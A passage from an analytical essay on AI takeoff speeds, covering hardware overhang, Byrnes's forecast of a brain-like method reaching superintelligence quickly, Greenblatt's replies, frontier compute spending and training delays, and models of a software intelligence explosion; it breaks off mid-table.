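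Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that a world without surplus hardware could acquire a surplus very quickly. In *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?* (2025), they imagine an AI that needs a significant fraction of the world's computing power. It might discover algorithms and chip designs that soon make it possible to run a thousand AIs, each smarter than a human and thinking thousands of times faster. They see plenty of room for improvement because a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb. The comparison shows that much more efficient intelligence is physically possible, but not that an AI could find the necessary methods quickly or run them on existing chips.

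Companies have designed their machines around today's neural networks, and a new method might need more memory, faster connections or a different kind of processor. The chess experimenter argued that if human-level AI depends on special hardware, the vast stock of older machines may be useless to it, and the overhang will be small until factories have made enough of the new kind. Premise 3 is therefore most plausible for improvements to current methods and less certain for very different methods such as brain-like AI, though a method that needed very little computing could still run on chips that suited it poorly.

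Ownership of hardware determines who could exploit a surplus. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom considers a case in which researchers publish their work, hardware is abundant and one final insight sets off an intelligence explosion. A group's chance of finding that insight might be roughly proportional to its size, so small groups would have a real chance. If everyone keeps their work secret, each group must make all the discoveries itself, and large groups have a much greater advantage. The leading companies now keep many of their methods secret and also own or rent the largest collections of chips. A small group that found the missing idea would still need access to those chips, unless the method was efficient enough to run on the few it could afford.

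## A new method that needs far less computing power

If a new method required very little computing, a small group that discovered it would not need the leading companies' chips. Steven Byrnes thinks such a method exists and that somebody will eventually find it. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he forecasts that a different kind of learning system will overtake language models and go from unimpressive to superintelligent within two years, perhaps within a single training run. By superintelligence he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He guesses this will happen between about 2030 and 2050, but says nobody really knows.

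### The brain as an existence proof

Byrnes notes that people can write a business plan, found a company and build it up to a billion dollars of yearly revenue without help from any other kind of intelligence. In 2025, AI systems still needed people to keep such a project on track. He believes that language models will never be able to do it alone, whatever developers add to them, though he doesn't argue for this in the essay. But some algorithm can do it, because the human brain does.

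Byrnes credits most of this ability to the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which consists of about 100 million similar units. He thinks the cortex starts out nearly random and runs much the same learning method everywhere. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome, which is small, so the method can't be very complicated. Yet people with brains built this way invented farming, science and rockets. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of how the cortex works, and no simulation based on them does anything impressive, so he thinks something important remains to be discovered.

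Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely turn up many years after they became possible, which suggests that somebody would already have found such a valuable method if it existed. But he gives a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also compared the missing method to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that carried a million-dollar prize and was still open when he wrote. AI helped to prove the hypothesis in November 2026. Because the problem dates from 1859, it still shows that a solution can take a long time to find. But AI's role in the proof makes another of Byrnes's expectations look less likely, namely that language models will be ordinary research tools in the search for the new method, much like a search engine.

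Researchers may also have found the core already. One reader of the essay pointed out that rival designs such as Mamba and xLSTM match the transformer but don't substantially beat it, which suggests that most gains come from scale. Another reader replied that these designs may share a limit because they share an overall approach.

### How much computing the brain does

Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics card could run a human-level AI at human speed, and could even train one from scratch. He bases this largely on estimates of how much computing the brain does. A common way to make such an estimate is to count the electrical pulses, or spikes, that pass through synapses, the connections between neurons:

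brain computation = number of synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike through a synapse

Carlsmith (2020) investigated the question in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, using four methods of estimation and advice from more than 30 experts. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does. For the formula above, he used 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, 0.1 to 1 spikes per second and 1 to 100 FLOP per spike. Multiplying the low values gives 10^13 FLOP per second, and multiplying the high values gives 10^17.

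In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes argues for the lower part of this range and calls 10^14 FLOP per second a very conservative upper bound. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a much higher median, 3 × 10^17, for a human-level system five years after the first one. The graphics card Byrnes has in mind, Nvidia's RTX 4090, performs about 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP per second.

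| Estimate | FLOP per second | Equivalent in RTX 4090 cards |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's inputs, low end | 10^13 | about 1/8 |
| Byrnes's upper bound | 10^14 | about 1 |
| Carlsmith's "more likely than not enough" | 10^15 | 12 |
| Carlsmith's inputs, high end | 10^17 | 1,200 |
| Metaculus median | 3 × 10^17 | 3,600 |

Yudkowsky's estimates are much lower than any of these. He has said that a superintelligence could probably design a human-level AI that runs on a 286, a chip from 1982, and that human programmers might eventually get one to run on a home computer from 1995.

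Byrnes thinks the figure for the brain overstates the computing power an AI would need, because reproducing what a machine does takes much less computation than simulating its parts. The Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer struggled to imitate it perfectly on a 3-gigahertz computer, which is a thousand times faster, but rougher imitations had run well on 25-megahertz machines in the 1990s. Similarly, a programmer who understood the brain's method could leave out most of the biology.

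Memory could be a tighter limit than speed. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of information. He raised that limit to about 100 gigabytes in 2024, after a reader pointed out that Kim Peek had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. The RTX 4090 graphics card has 24 gigabytes of memory. The AI researcher Jacob Cannell thinks that training a human-level AI would take around 1,000 graphics cards, because of the memory required rather than the amount of calculation.

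These estimates make it plausible that human-level intelligence can run on cheap hardware, but they don't show when anyone will learn how to do it. Byrnes's figure is also for a mature system, about three years after the method has become widely known. He gives a 75% chance that one high-end gaming computer from 2023 would be enough by then. If he is badly wrong, he thinks the most likely reason is that researchers will miss an important principle the brain uses and make up for it with vastly more computing.

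The compute needed for training is even less certain. A brain that performs 10^14 FLOP per second uses about 6 × 10^22 FLOP in 20 years, less than a thousandth of the compute used in the largest AI training runs. But researchers might also have to repeat part of the evolutionary search that produced the newborn brain. Byrnes thinks a small team could use trial and error to work out whatever evolution built in. One participant in the discussion of his essay estimated that 3 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a human lifetime's worth, cost about $200,000 in 2025. Many groups can already afford to try, so each year without success is weak evidence that such a method is hard to find.

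People also appear to learn from far less data than AI does. A 12-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while a leading language model trains on tens of trillions of word fragments. Part of the difference comes from what people know before they start a task. In 2018, when Dubey and colleagues disguised the familiar objects in a simple video game, the time people needed to finish it rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. Children also learn from sight, sound and touch, but Byrnes argues that the volume of sensory data can't explain much, because people born blind, or both deaf and blind, are about as capable as anyone else.

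### From unimpressive to superhuman

Byrnes expects the new method to need only 0 to 30 person-years of work between its first impressive results and superintelligence. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI development, the same progress takes millions of person-years. A hundred researchers could do 30 person-years of work in under four months.

His main reason is that the new method would not learn by imitation. Language models become useful quickly because they reproduce what people have written, but it is less clear how they can go beyond that. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did when it learned chess and Go only by playing against itself. Getting such a system to the level of a skilled person is hard, but Byrnes argues that whatever got it there should take it further with more training and little extra research. It could then also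 think faster, use more artificial neurons and share what it learned among copies.

He also argues that progress would be slow only if something held it back. A bottleneck would have to let the system do impressive things while keeping it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he can't think of one. If researchers got stuck, they could consult some 100,000 papers on the details of the brain.

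Hardly anyone would notice the early stages, because language models already do so much that a rival would attract little money or attention until it could do something they can't. Its developers would need few chips, so they would have no urgent reason to sell a product, and engineers would rather improve the system than prepare it for customers. Byrnes expects superintelligence to arrive before anyone has deployed the method widely, in a world that otherwise looks much like the present. On this forecast, the alignment window for the new system is at most two years and might be close to zero.

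### Two schools

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes an old dispute in machine learning between two schools over how much work it takes to turn the first version of a method into a mature one. One school holds that people who try to do something with machine learning very quickly get close to the best efficiency that their data and hardware allow. The other expects there to be many possible improvements, which take many thousands of person-years to find and together raise efficiency by orders of magnitude.

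Byrnes leans towards the first school, which he loosely associates with Paul Christiano. In 2018 Christiano thought it plausible that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the hardware, data and ordinary software of 2017, could nearly match 2017's AI in three years. That is 60 person-years, close to Byrnes's figure. Christiano still expects gradual progress because, if researchers quickly use up the ideas available to them, the supply of hardware and data determines how fast AI improves. Methods that mature quickly would cause a jump only if researchers had overlooked an entire method, which Byrnes also assumes.

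He thinks the history of language models mildly favours the first school, since by his accounting their core algorithms have improved less than tenfold since 2018, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction. But he allows that a hasty first program might run 20 times less efficiently than a well-tuned one on the same machines. If the first version of the new method fell short by factors of both 10 and 20, training it would take 200 times the brain figure of 6 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, a little over half of what OpenAI used for GPT-4. A leading company could easily afford this, unlike someone working in a basement.

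Byrnes gives two reasons why the new method would mature faster than language models did. It would not depend on carefully prepared human data, and its small training runs would let researchers test ideas quickly. The second reason applies only if training needs little computing power from the start, but getting it to that point may be much of the work of developing the method.

### The argument from human evolution

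Human evolution seems to offer a precedent for a sudden rise in ability. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated only several million years ago, a short time by evolutionary standards, yet only the human lineage has reached the Moon. Yudkowsky and others infer that a fairly small change in a mind's design can greatly increase its abilities, and that AI may make a similar leap.

Christiano replied in *Takeoff Speeds* that evolution selected for reproductive success, and an individual ape gained little from being slightly better at science or at passing on knowledge. Those abilities therefore stayed far below what a chimpanzee-like brain could have supported, and improved quickly once they began to matter for survival. AI developers deliberately select for useful abilities, so they should make the easy improvements as they go.

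Whether this reply works depends partly on why other apes lack culture. Evolution may have missed changes that would have benefited the whole group, because language is no use to a speaker without a listener. That would support Christiano. But culture may also be nearly worthless until other abilities are in place. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the skill survives for an average of 10 generations, and at 95% it survives for 20. A small improvement in copying can thus greatly increase how much knowledge a group accumulates. If culture depends on other abilities in this way, developers who selected for it all along would still see a sharp rise.

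Developers can miss useful methods too. Many AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book about them in 1969. Researchers today are trying to produce useful abilities, but they may be working on the wrong methods, as Byrnes believes they are.

Another argument against Byrnes comes from evolution, which works by small steps that usually each have to be useful by themselves. One participant in the discussion of *Foom & Doom 1* inferred that the brain's method probably combines many separate innovations, say 20, each of which would make an AI somewhat smarter. Researchers might find a few of them, build a mediocre general AI and then need years to find the rest. Another participant answered that although engineers developed the steam engine through a series of working machines, someone who copies a modern engine piece by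 piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Byrnes accepts that the parts might be useful separately, but thinks that a system without all the essential ones would not do anything that language models can't already do.

### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt thinks progress would be more gradual even with a new method. In his replies to the essay, he argues that developers will have a weaker version of the method before the complete one, will probably combine it with language models, and will run it on the largest machines they have. He therefore expects somebody to automate large parts of AI research on a big cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He notes that the core of a modern language model would fit in a 30-page guide, but developers needed years of work to reach today's systems.

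Byrnes doubts that combining the methods would help. A system trained to imitate learns to repeat a puzzling remark instead of asking what it means, as a person would, and he thinks the habit of repeating things would hinder a brain-like learner. Greenblatt answers that people also learn a great deal from others, and that developers could surely find some way to use so much human text.

They also interpret the history of Go differently. Greenblatt estimates that each tenfold increase in compute raised AlphaZero's skill by two to four standard deviations, as measured among human players. At that rate, going from a skilled player to one far beyond the best human would take 30 to 300 times more compute, or about 1.4 to 2.3 years of progress at the 12-fold yearly growth in effective compute assumed earlier. For AI in general, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase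 once systems match top experts, so the same improvement would take more than four years.

Greenblatt gives a rough 3% chance that a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s (a type of high-end AI chip) will take a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group has built powerful AI. The estimate assumes that other developers are not deliberately holding back. He calls the number unstable and says he would go slightly higher if he were making a forecast, out of deference to people who disagree. The figure is not his probability for Byrnes's whole forecast, which allows up to two years.

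He considers a huge jump from some new idea more likely. He defines this as at least two years of overall AI progress, or perhaps 400 times as much effective compute. He warns that the conversion to compute may mean little if current methods have limits that more compute can't overcome. He puts the chance of such a jump at about 10% before AI can fully automate AI research, and about 20% at any point before extreme superintelligence. Given the thousandfold gap assumed earlier between visible and dangerous systems, a 400-fold gain would remove almost nine-tenths of the alignment window. So someone can reject the basement scenario and still think there is a substantial chance of a jump that matters a great deal for alignment.

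Greenblatt and Mallen suggest that the reasoning models of 2024, o1 and o3, may have been a large enough advance to start a period of fast progress. But Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models brought a tenfold gain, well below 400-fold.

### Investment and the progress of language models

Greenblatt counts the huge investment in AI as evidence for gradual progress. If useful systems come before superintelligent ones, companies should invest heavily in them, and they have. The older view of a sudden takeoff implied almost nothing about investment, and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to have much economic effect before the takeoff. Greenblatt thinks this evidence favours gradual progress by about two to one. Someone who had given the two views equal odds would move to 67% for gradual progress, while someone 95% sure of a sudden takeoff would still be about 90% sure. The investment is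 weaker evidence against Byrnes's view, because he agrees that language models are useful and expects the jump to come from something else.

Language models' progress since 2025 is harder to reconcile with Byrnes's view. They have improved very quickly on ARC-AGI-3 and on long software tasks, and he can't easily attribute this to a different kind of system, because his use of "language model" includes reinforcement learning, tools and other additions. But neither achievement amounts to running a company unaided, and the models' failure to design useful evaluations for METR suggests that they still struggle with open-ended work.

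Byrnes expects the new method to look like a niche research topic until shortly before it succeeds, so the lack of a visible rival to language models is only weak evidence against his view. His view would gain support if language models stalled for a long time, or if a new system, after a small training run, did something they can't do and then improved greatly within months. If the new system needed a huge cluster and years of refinement, Greenblatt's account would be more plausible.

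Language models may also become good enough to find the new method themselves. In 2025 Greenblatt gave a 65% chance that, if human-level AI arrived before 2035, it would come mainly from scaling up language models. He gave only about 30% for superintelligence, so a different method could well come afterwards. Byrnes says that even if language models discover it, his concern is what happens next. But in that case the discovery would probably happen inside a leading company, which could immediately try the method on far more than one graphics card.

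## The money and time needed to turn an idea into a frontier system

A leading company can start testing a new method on thousands of chips within days, but training a frontier system with it takes much more money and time. Premise 4 is that neither money nor testing delays the use of an idea for long. Whether this is true depends largely on who has the idea and which part of the system it changes.

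### What high costs do to a field

When every advance needs a large investment, progress can go no faster than companies can raise money and build, and few companies can take part. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined. Outsiders can also see large projects coming. Epoch AI uses satellite images to work out when builders clear the land, put on the roofs and install the cooling equipment.

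High costs also encourage companies to make small efficiency improvements early. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A method that saved 1% of that would be worth almost $100 million a quarter, enough to pay many engineers to develop it. A group that spends $1 million a quarter would save only $10,000 and probably wouldn't develop the method. Expensive fields should therefore have fewer easy improvements left to make all at once.

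A cheap idea has the opposite effects. It needs no new buildings, so there is no construction to delay it or reveal it in satellite images. Many more groups can afford to try it. If little has ever been spent in its field, the first serious effort may make many small gains at once, as Christiano believes DeepMind did in Go.

### Spending and construction in late 2026

Frontier AI is now about as capital-intensive as any industry has ever been. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and expect to spend $720–740 billion over the full year. That annual total is nearly three times the level of two years before, according to Chang (2026) in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*. With a fifth company included, it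 could reach $828 billion, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*.

Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, which it will pay off over roughly two decades (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI.

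A one-gigawatt data centre needs about $38 billion up front and can take years to bring into operation. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. GlobeSt (2026), reporting on Epoch AI's map of gigawatt-scale projects, gives a wider range, from just over a year to about 3.6 years. After the roof is on, Epoch AI normally allows another 150 days for fitting out the interior, installing the racks and connecting the network.

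Chip plants take even longer to build. C.C. Wei, who runs TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the leading AI chips, says a new plant takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full production, according to the industry website SemiWiki. The market research firm TrendForce cites a study of 635 plants from 1990 to 2020, which found that the average time from groundbreaking to production was 682 days worldwide and 736 in the United States. With practice, TSMC has reportedly cut its American construction time from about three years to between one and a half and two, according to TrendForce.

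Physical supply currently seems to be a tighter limit than money. Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were delivering capacity late. Anthropic rented $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts in the third quarter, even though such compute costs significantly more than compute bought years ahead. These rentals were the main reason for its operating loss. In an August case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute. Financing could become a tighter limit, however. In June, Epoch AI found that five of the largest technology companies were on course, by the third quarter, to spend more on capital investment than their operations brought in.

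None of this would much delay a leading company whose new idea runs on chips it already controls. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data centres hold the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips, each of which can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second. At 35% of that speed, the whole stock could complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in about 20 days, and a tenth of it could do so in about 200. No company would use its whole stock for one run, because the chips are spread over several sites and customers are using many of them. But the company would have to take chips from other projects rather than raise money to buy more. It could also try to rent more, since the five best-resourced AI developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute.

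### How much goes on experiments

Companies spend most of their research compute on running experiments, generating synthetic data and training models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much went to the final training runs of released models. Their figures for MiniMax and Z.ai rely on documents that the two companies published before selling shares in Hong Kong.

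| Company | Period | Research compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP, because chips sit idle more often during research, while jobs fail or people fix bugs. The MiniMax figure also depends on a very uncertain estimate for the company's video models, without which it would be about 12%.

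If most of the money goes to exploration, a competitor who learns what the exploration found can skip much of it. Denain and Wu would therefore expect followers to spend a larger share on final training runs. MiniMax fits this pattern, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation. Z.ai doesn't clearly fit it, and three companies are too few to show whether the pattern holds.

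At the utilisation assumed above, a final run of 10^27 FLOP takes about 800 million chip-hours. Denain and Wu assume a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, which puts the run at $1.2–2.4 billion. That is only an eighth to a quarter of what Anthropic now spends on compute and infrastructure in three months.

### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, is the standard example of ideas replacing money. Josephson compares its final training run with that of Llama 3.1 405B, released by Meta five months earlier. DeepSeek used 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, while Meta used 30.84 million on H100s, about 11 times as many. DeepSeek also had worse hardware, since the H800 has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and slower links to other chips. V3 still matched or beat the Llama model on many standard tests. At $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, DeepSeek's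 run would have cost $4–8 million and Meta's $46–93 million.

A rule of thumb shows where most of the saving came from:

training compute ≈ 6 × weights used per word fragment × word fragments in the training text

The two companies trained on similar amounts of text, 14.8 trillion fragments for V3 and about 15.6 trillion for Llama. But Llama uses all 405 billion of its weights for every fragment, while V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for V3 and 3.8 × 10^25 for Llama, a ratio of 11.5, so nearly all the difference in chip-hours comes from the smaller number of active weights. DeepSeek's other improvements, such as a more compact form of attention and less precise arithmetic, helped it train such a model well on inferior chips.

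Google researchers had already applied mixture of experts to large language models in 2017. Meta knew about the method but chose an ordinary dense network because it expected the training to be more stable. DeepSeek got its saving by making the seven-year-old method work reliably at a large scale, which took a good deal of engineering. Its saving is therefore poor evidence that a new idea can reach the frontier in a few weeks.

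The famous low price also covers only V3's final training run, because DeepSeek's technical report excludes earlier research and experiments from the total. If that run took the same share of research compute as the runs in the table above, and chips cost $2 an hour, the full amount would be about $25–58 million. That is still cheap, but the range is a guess and leaves out salaries. The reported total also excludes the training of another DeepSeek model, from which DeepSeek distilled some of V3's reasoning ability.

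The Llama figure also excludes Meta's experiments, so the ratio of 11 may be a fair comparison of the two final runs. But it doesn't measure how much less DeepSeek spent on the whole project.

### Do cheaper methods reduce spending?

In January 2025 many investors thought that more efficient AI would reduce spending on compute, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a single day after DeepSeek's success became widely known. Spending then rose faster than before. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) calls this a classic Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century economist who argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. As compute gets cheaper, people find so many more uses for it that total spending rises.

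Dario Amodei describes the same thing inside AI companies. In a passage Josephson quotes, he writes that developers put all their efficiency gains into smarter models, and that only their financial resources limit them. Anthropic's accounts are consistent with this. Its spending on compute and infrastructure has risen about 90-fold, from $433 million in 2023 to close to $40 billion a year now, while software has probably become several times as efficient each year. Efficiency gains clearly haven't prevented this increase, though they may not have caused it, since customers and investors were also offering these companies far more money.

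If the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls tenfold a year, matching a training run that costs $500 million today will cost about $5 million in two years, even if chips get no cheaper. High costs therefore limit who can reach the frontier first, but do much less to stop others from matching what the leaders could do two years earlier. A single idea that cut the required compute a hundredfold would remove that two-year delay.

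### From a small test to a released model

Researchers usually try an idea in a small network first, which can be quick. The largest model in the paper that introduced the transformer took three and a half days to train on eight chips. If the result looks good, researchers repeat the test in larger networks and check that the idea still helps when combined with everything else the company uses. In a talk at Anthropic in September 2023, Tom Davidson said that the large experiments behind much software progress can take weeks or months. He considered this the strongest objection to very rapid software progress, though not a decisive one.

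Next comes the final training run. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, so the 2.788 million chip-hours took about 57 days. Davidson uses three months as a typical length. The company then has to post-train the model, test it and prepare it for customers. OpenAI finished training the base version of GPT-4 in August 2022 and released the model seven months later, in March 2023. Denain and Wu assume a gap of one quarter between a company's spending on a model and its release, which may be closer to current practice.

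Commercial pressure can lead companies to shorten these stages and release a less capable model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 partly because scaling up the new kind of post-training further would have taken too long. A new method may therefore first reach the public in a version well below its potential, which gives outsiders some chance to study it before anyone scales it up fully.

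### Why promising methods fail at scale

Companies can't safely skip the larger tests, because small tests are often misleading. Some methods lose their advantage as training runs grow. Suppose, as an invented example, that a method makes compute 1.3 times as productive at 10^20 FLOP, but this factor shrinks by 10% with every tenfold increase in compute. The factor falls to 1 between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP. At 10^26 FLOP it is 0.69, so the method wastes almost a third of the compute. Such a decline would be easy to miss in a short series of small runs.

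Large models can also have different bottlenecks from small ones. Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model's attention mechanism needs. When it appeared in 2019, researchers mainly tested it on small models, which had memory to spare, so it didn't look very useful. It became important once models had grown. Conversely, a method that relies on plentiful memory can look excellent in a small model but slow a large one down.

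Testing many ideas produces false positives. If researchers try 200 changes that do nothing, and each measurement has a typical error of 1%, the best of them will usually appear to give a gain of nearly 3%. Retesting the apparent winners removes most of these false positives. Some faults show up only in long runs. If a change makes training break down once in every trillion word fragments, a test on ten billion fragments will almost certainly miss it.

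### How long the transformer and reasoning models took

Google researchers published the transformer in June 2017 as a method for translation. OpenAI released its first GPT model, with 117 million weights, a year later. GPT-2 followed in February 2019 with 1.5 billion, and GPT-3 in May 2020 with 175 billion. Most of the public first noticed the technology in November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT. GPT-3, which could do a wide range of tasks from a few examples, thus came almost three years after the transformer paper, and ChatGPT, a mass-market product, came nearly five and a half years after it.

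Part of this delay came from hardware. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, over 10,000 times as much as the largest model in the 2017 paper. That part of the delay would be much shorter now, because the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek used for V3 could do GPT-3's training in about five days at 35% of peak speed. But people also needed time to discover what the transformer was good for. Nobody knew in 2017 that predicting text on a huge scale would produce a general-purpose system, and each larger model was partly an experiment to see whether the improvement would continue.

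Reasoning models came out much faster. OpenAI reportedly had a prototype by November 2023 and released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, ten months later, in September 2024. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, in January 2025. The idea probably predates OpenAI's reported prototype, in which case the delay there was longer than ten months. The reasoning ability also came largely from post-training, so OpenAI could build on models it already had.

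These cases suggest that the delay has shrunk from years to months, at least for ideas that fit existing models and whose value is obvious early. But two examples are weak evidence, and the transformer was the bigger change. An idea as unfamiliar as the transformer was in 2017 might again need a year or two before anyone knew how to use it, however many chips were available.

### A minimum delay

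For an idea that requires a new model, the stages add up:

delay = small tests + larger tests + final training + post-training and release

| Stage | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Small tests | 4 days | 1 month |
| Larger tests | 3 weeks | 4 months |
| Final training | 1 month | 3 months |
| Post-training, safety tests and release | 3 months | 7 months |
| Total | about 5 months | 15 months |

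The times for larger tests are an interpretation of Davidson's "weeks or months", and the slow case for small tests is a guess. The final stage is the easiest for companies to cut because they can use a model internally before they release it. In the fast case, they would have a trained base model less than two months after the first test. A dangerous system could therefore exist well before outsiders knew about it.

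More people and chips can shorten some of this work. A company can test a hundred ideas at the same time instead of one after another, and a larger cluster can finish a given training run sooner. But each adjustment of a network's weights depends on the one before, so the adjustments have to run in order. Extra chips let the network process more text per adjustment, but beyond a certain point this brings little benefit. Researchers also have to see the result of a medium-sized test before they know whether a large one is worth running. If nine months of the slow case have to run in sequence and the other six can be divided up, ten times the resources reduce the total from 15 months to 9.6, and unlimited resources reduce it only to nine, a limit that would also apply to automated researchers.

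Davidson points out that a very large efficiency gain reduces the training time needed to benefit from it. If software becomes 10,000 times as efficient, a company can train for one month instead of three and still get more than 3,000 times the effective compute of a three-month run with the old method. With a hundredfold gain, a nine-day run would match 900 days with the old method on the same machines. A twofold gain, however, would need a full-length run to be worth having. Training time therefore delays the largest jumps least, and those jumps would do the most to shorten the alignment window.

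Waiting for the next large training run can make progress less smooth. Companies start their largest runs only occasionally, so improvements accumulate in between. If three methods each double the value of compute and all go into the same run, the new model gets eight times as much value from its compute, even though no single idea was remarkable.

A delay in using a discovery gives alignment researchers more time only if it is longer than the window they would have had without the delay. In the earlier example with a thousandfold gap and tenfold yearly growth, a hundredfold discovery made just as the problem appeared left a window of one year. If developers need ten months to use the discovery, ordinary progress continues in the meantime, and two months remain after the jump, so the window is still one year. If they need 15 months, the system becomes dangerous as soon as they apply the method,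 so the window lasts 15 months.

In this example, a delay of less than a year doesn't lengthen the window. It does give alignment researchers time to study the new method in small models before the frontier system exists, but only if the problem shows up in small models and the discoverer lets them look for it there.

### Ideas that need no new training run

Many useful ideas avoid most of these stages because they change how people use a model or add a little training at the end. Prompting means finding better instructions for a model. Scaffolding is software around the model that can give it tools, keep notes and let it check its own work. According to Davidson, neither usually requires retraining, and fine-tuning, which trains an existing model a little further, often uses less than 1% of the original training compute. Each of these three methods can improve performance in a particular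 area more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and sometimes more than a twentyfold increase would.

An early example cost almost nothing. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added the sentence "Let's think step by step" to questions from an arithmetic test, which raised the score of a version of GPT-3 from 17.7% to 78.7%. The model already had most of the ability, but nobody had known how to elicit it. Anyone with access to the model could have used the method immediately.

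Premise 4 is clearly true of ideas like this. It is less clear that they can produce the kind of jump in premise 2, because they draw out what a model has already learned, and their largest gains have tended to be in narrow areas such as arithmetic. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems is an intermediate case. It goes further than prompting, but it can now take a great deal of compute, and OpenAI needed at least ten months to turn it into a product.

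The cheap ideas complicate safety testing because they also work on models that are already in use. Months after a company carefully tests and releases a model, a customer may find a prompt or build a tool that makes it much more capable than it was in the tests.

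## Whether automated research would feed on itself

AI systems could make it much faster to find better prompts, tools and other improvements that need little compute, since each improvement could also make the systems better at finding more. According to premise 5, automated research speeds up ideas more than hardware. If this feedback is strong enough, progress would keep accelerating even on a fixed stock of chips, which would be a software intelligence explosion.

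The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design even better machines (Ord, 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*). In 2013 Yudkowsky used evidence from chess programs, human evolution and economic growth to argue for such an explosion, which he thought might take years or only seconds.

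Software can complete the loop faster than hardware because a company can put an improved AI system to work almost at once, without waiting for factories. The AI workforce could also be huge. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10^13 word fragments a day. Models produced about 500,000 on research tasks lasting up to eight hours, so that output would equal the work of roughly 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ.

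That estimate assumes that an AI system as good as a human expert will cost no more to run than today's models. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, warns that the first such systems might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people.

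### The feedback model

Eth and Davidson imagine a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, its software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and progress slows. If it takes only three papers, they need a month and a half, and progress speeds up. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress slows only if the difficulty grows faster than the workforce.

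The standard model expresses this with the returns to research, r:

software efficiency ∝ (cumulative research)^r

Doubling all the research done so far doubles efficiency if r is 1 and quadruples it if r is 2. The model also assumes that AI research labour grows in proportion to efficiency.

To double efficiency, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But twice as many AI researchers are now doing the work. Dividing one by the other gives

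time for a doubling ÷ time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

At r = 1.2, for example, each doubling takes 78% more research than the one before, but the doubled workforce finishes it in 11% less time. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. The last column of the table shows how long that takes if the first doubling takes a month.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
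|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 53 months |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 25 months |
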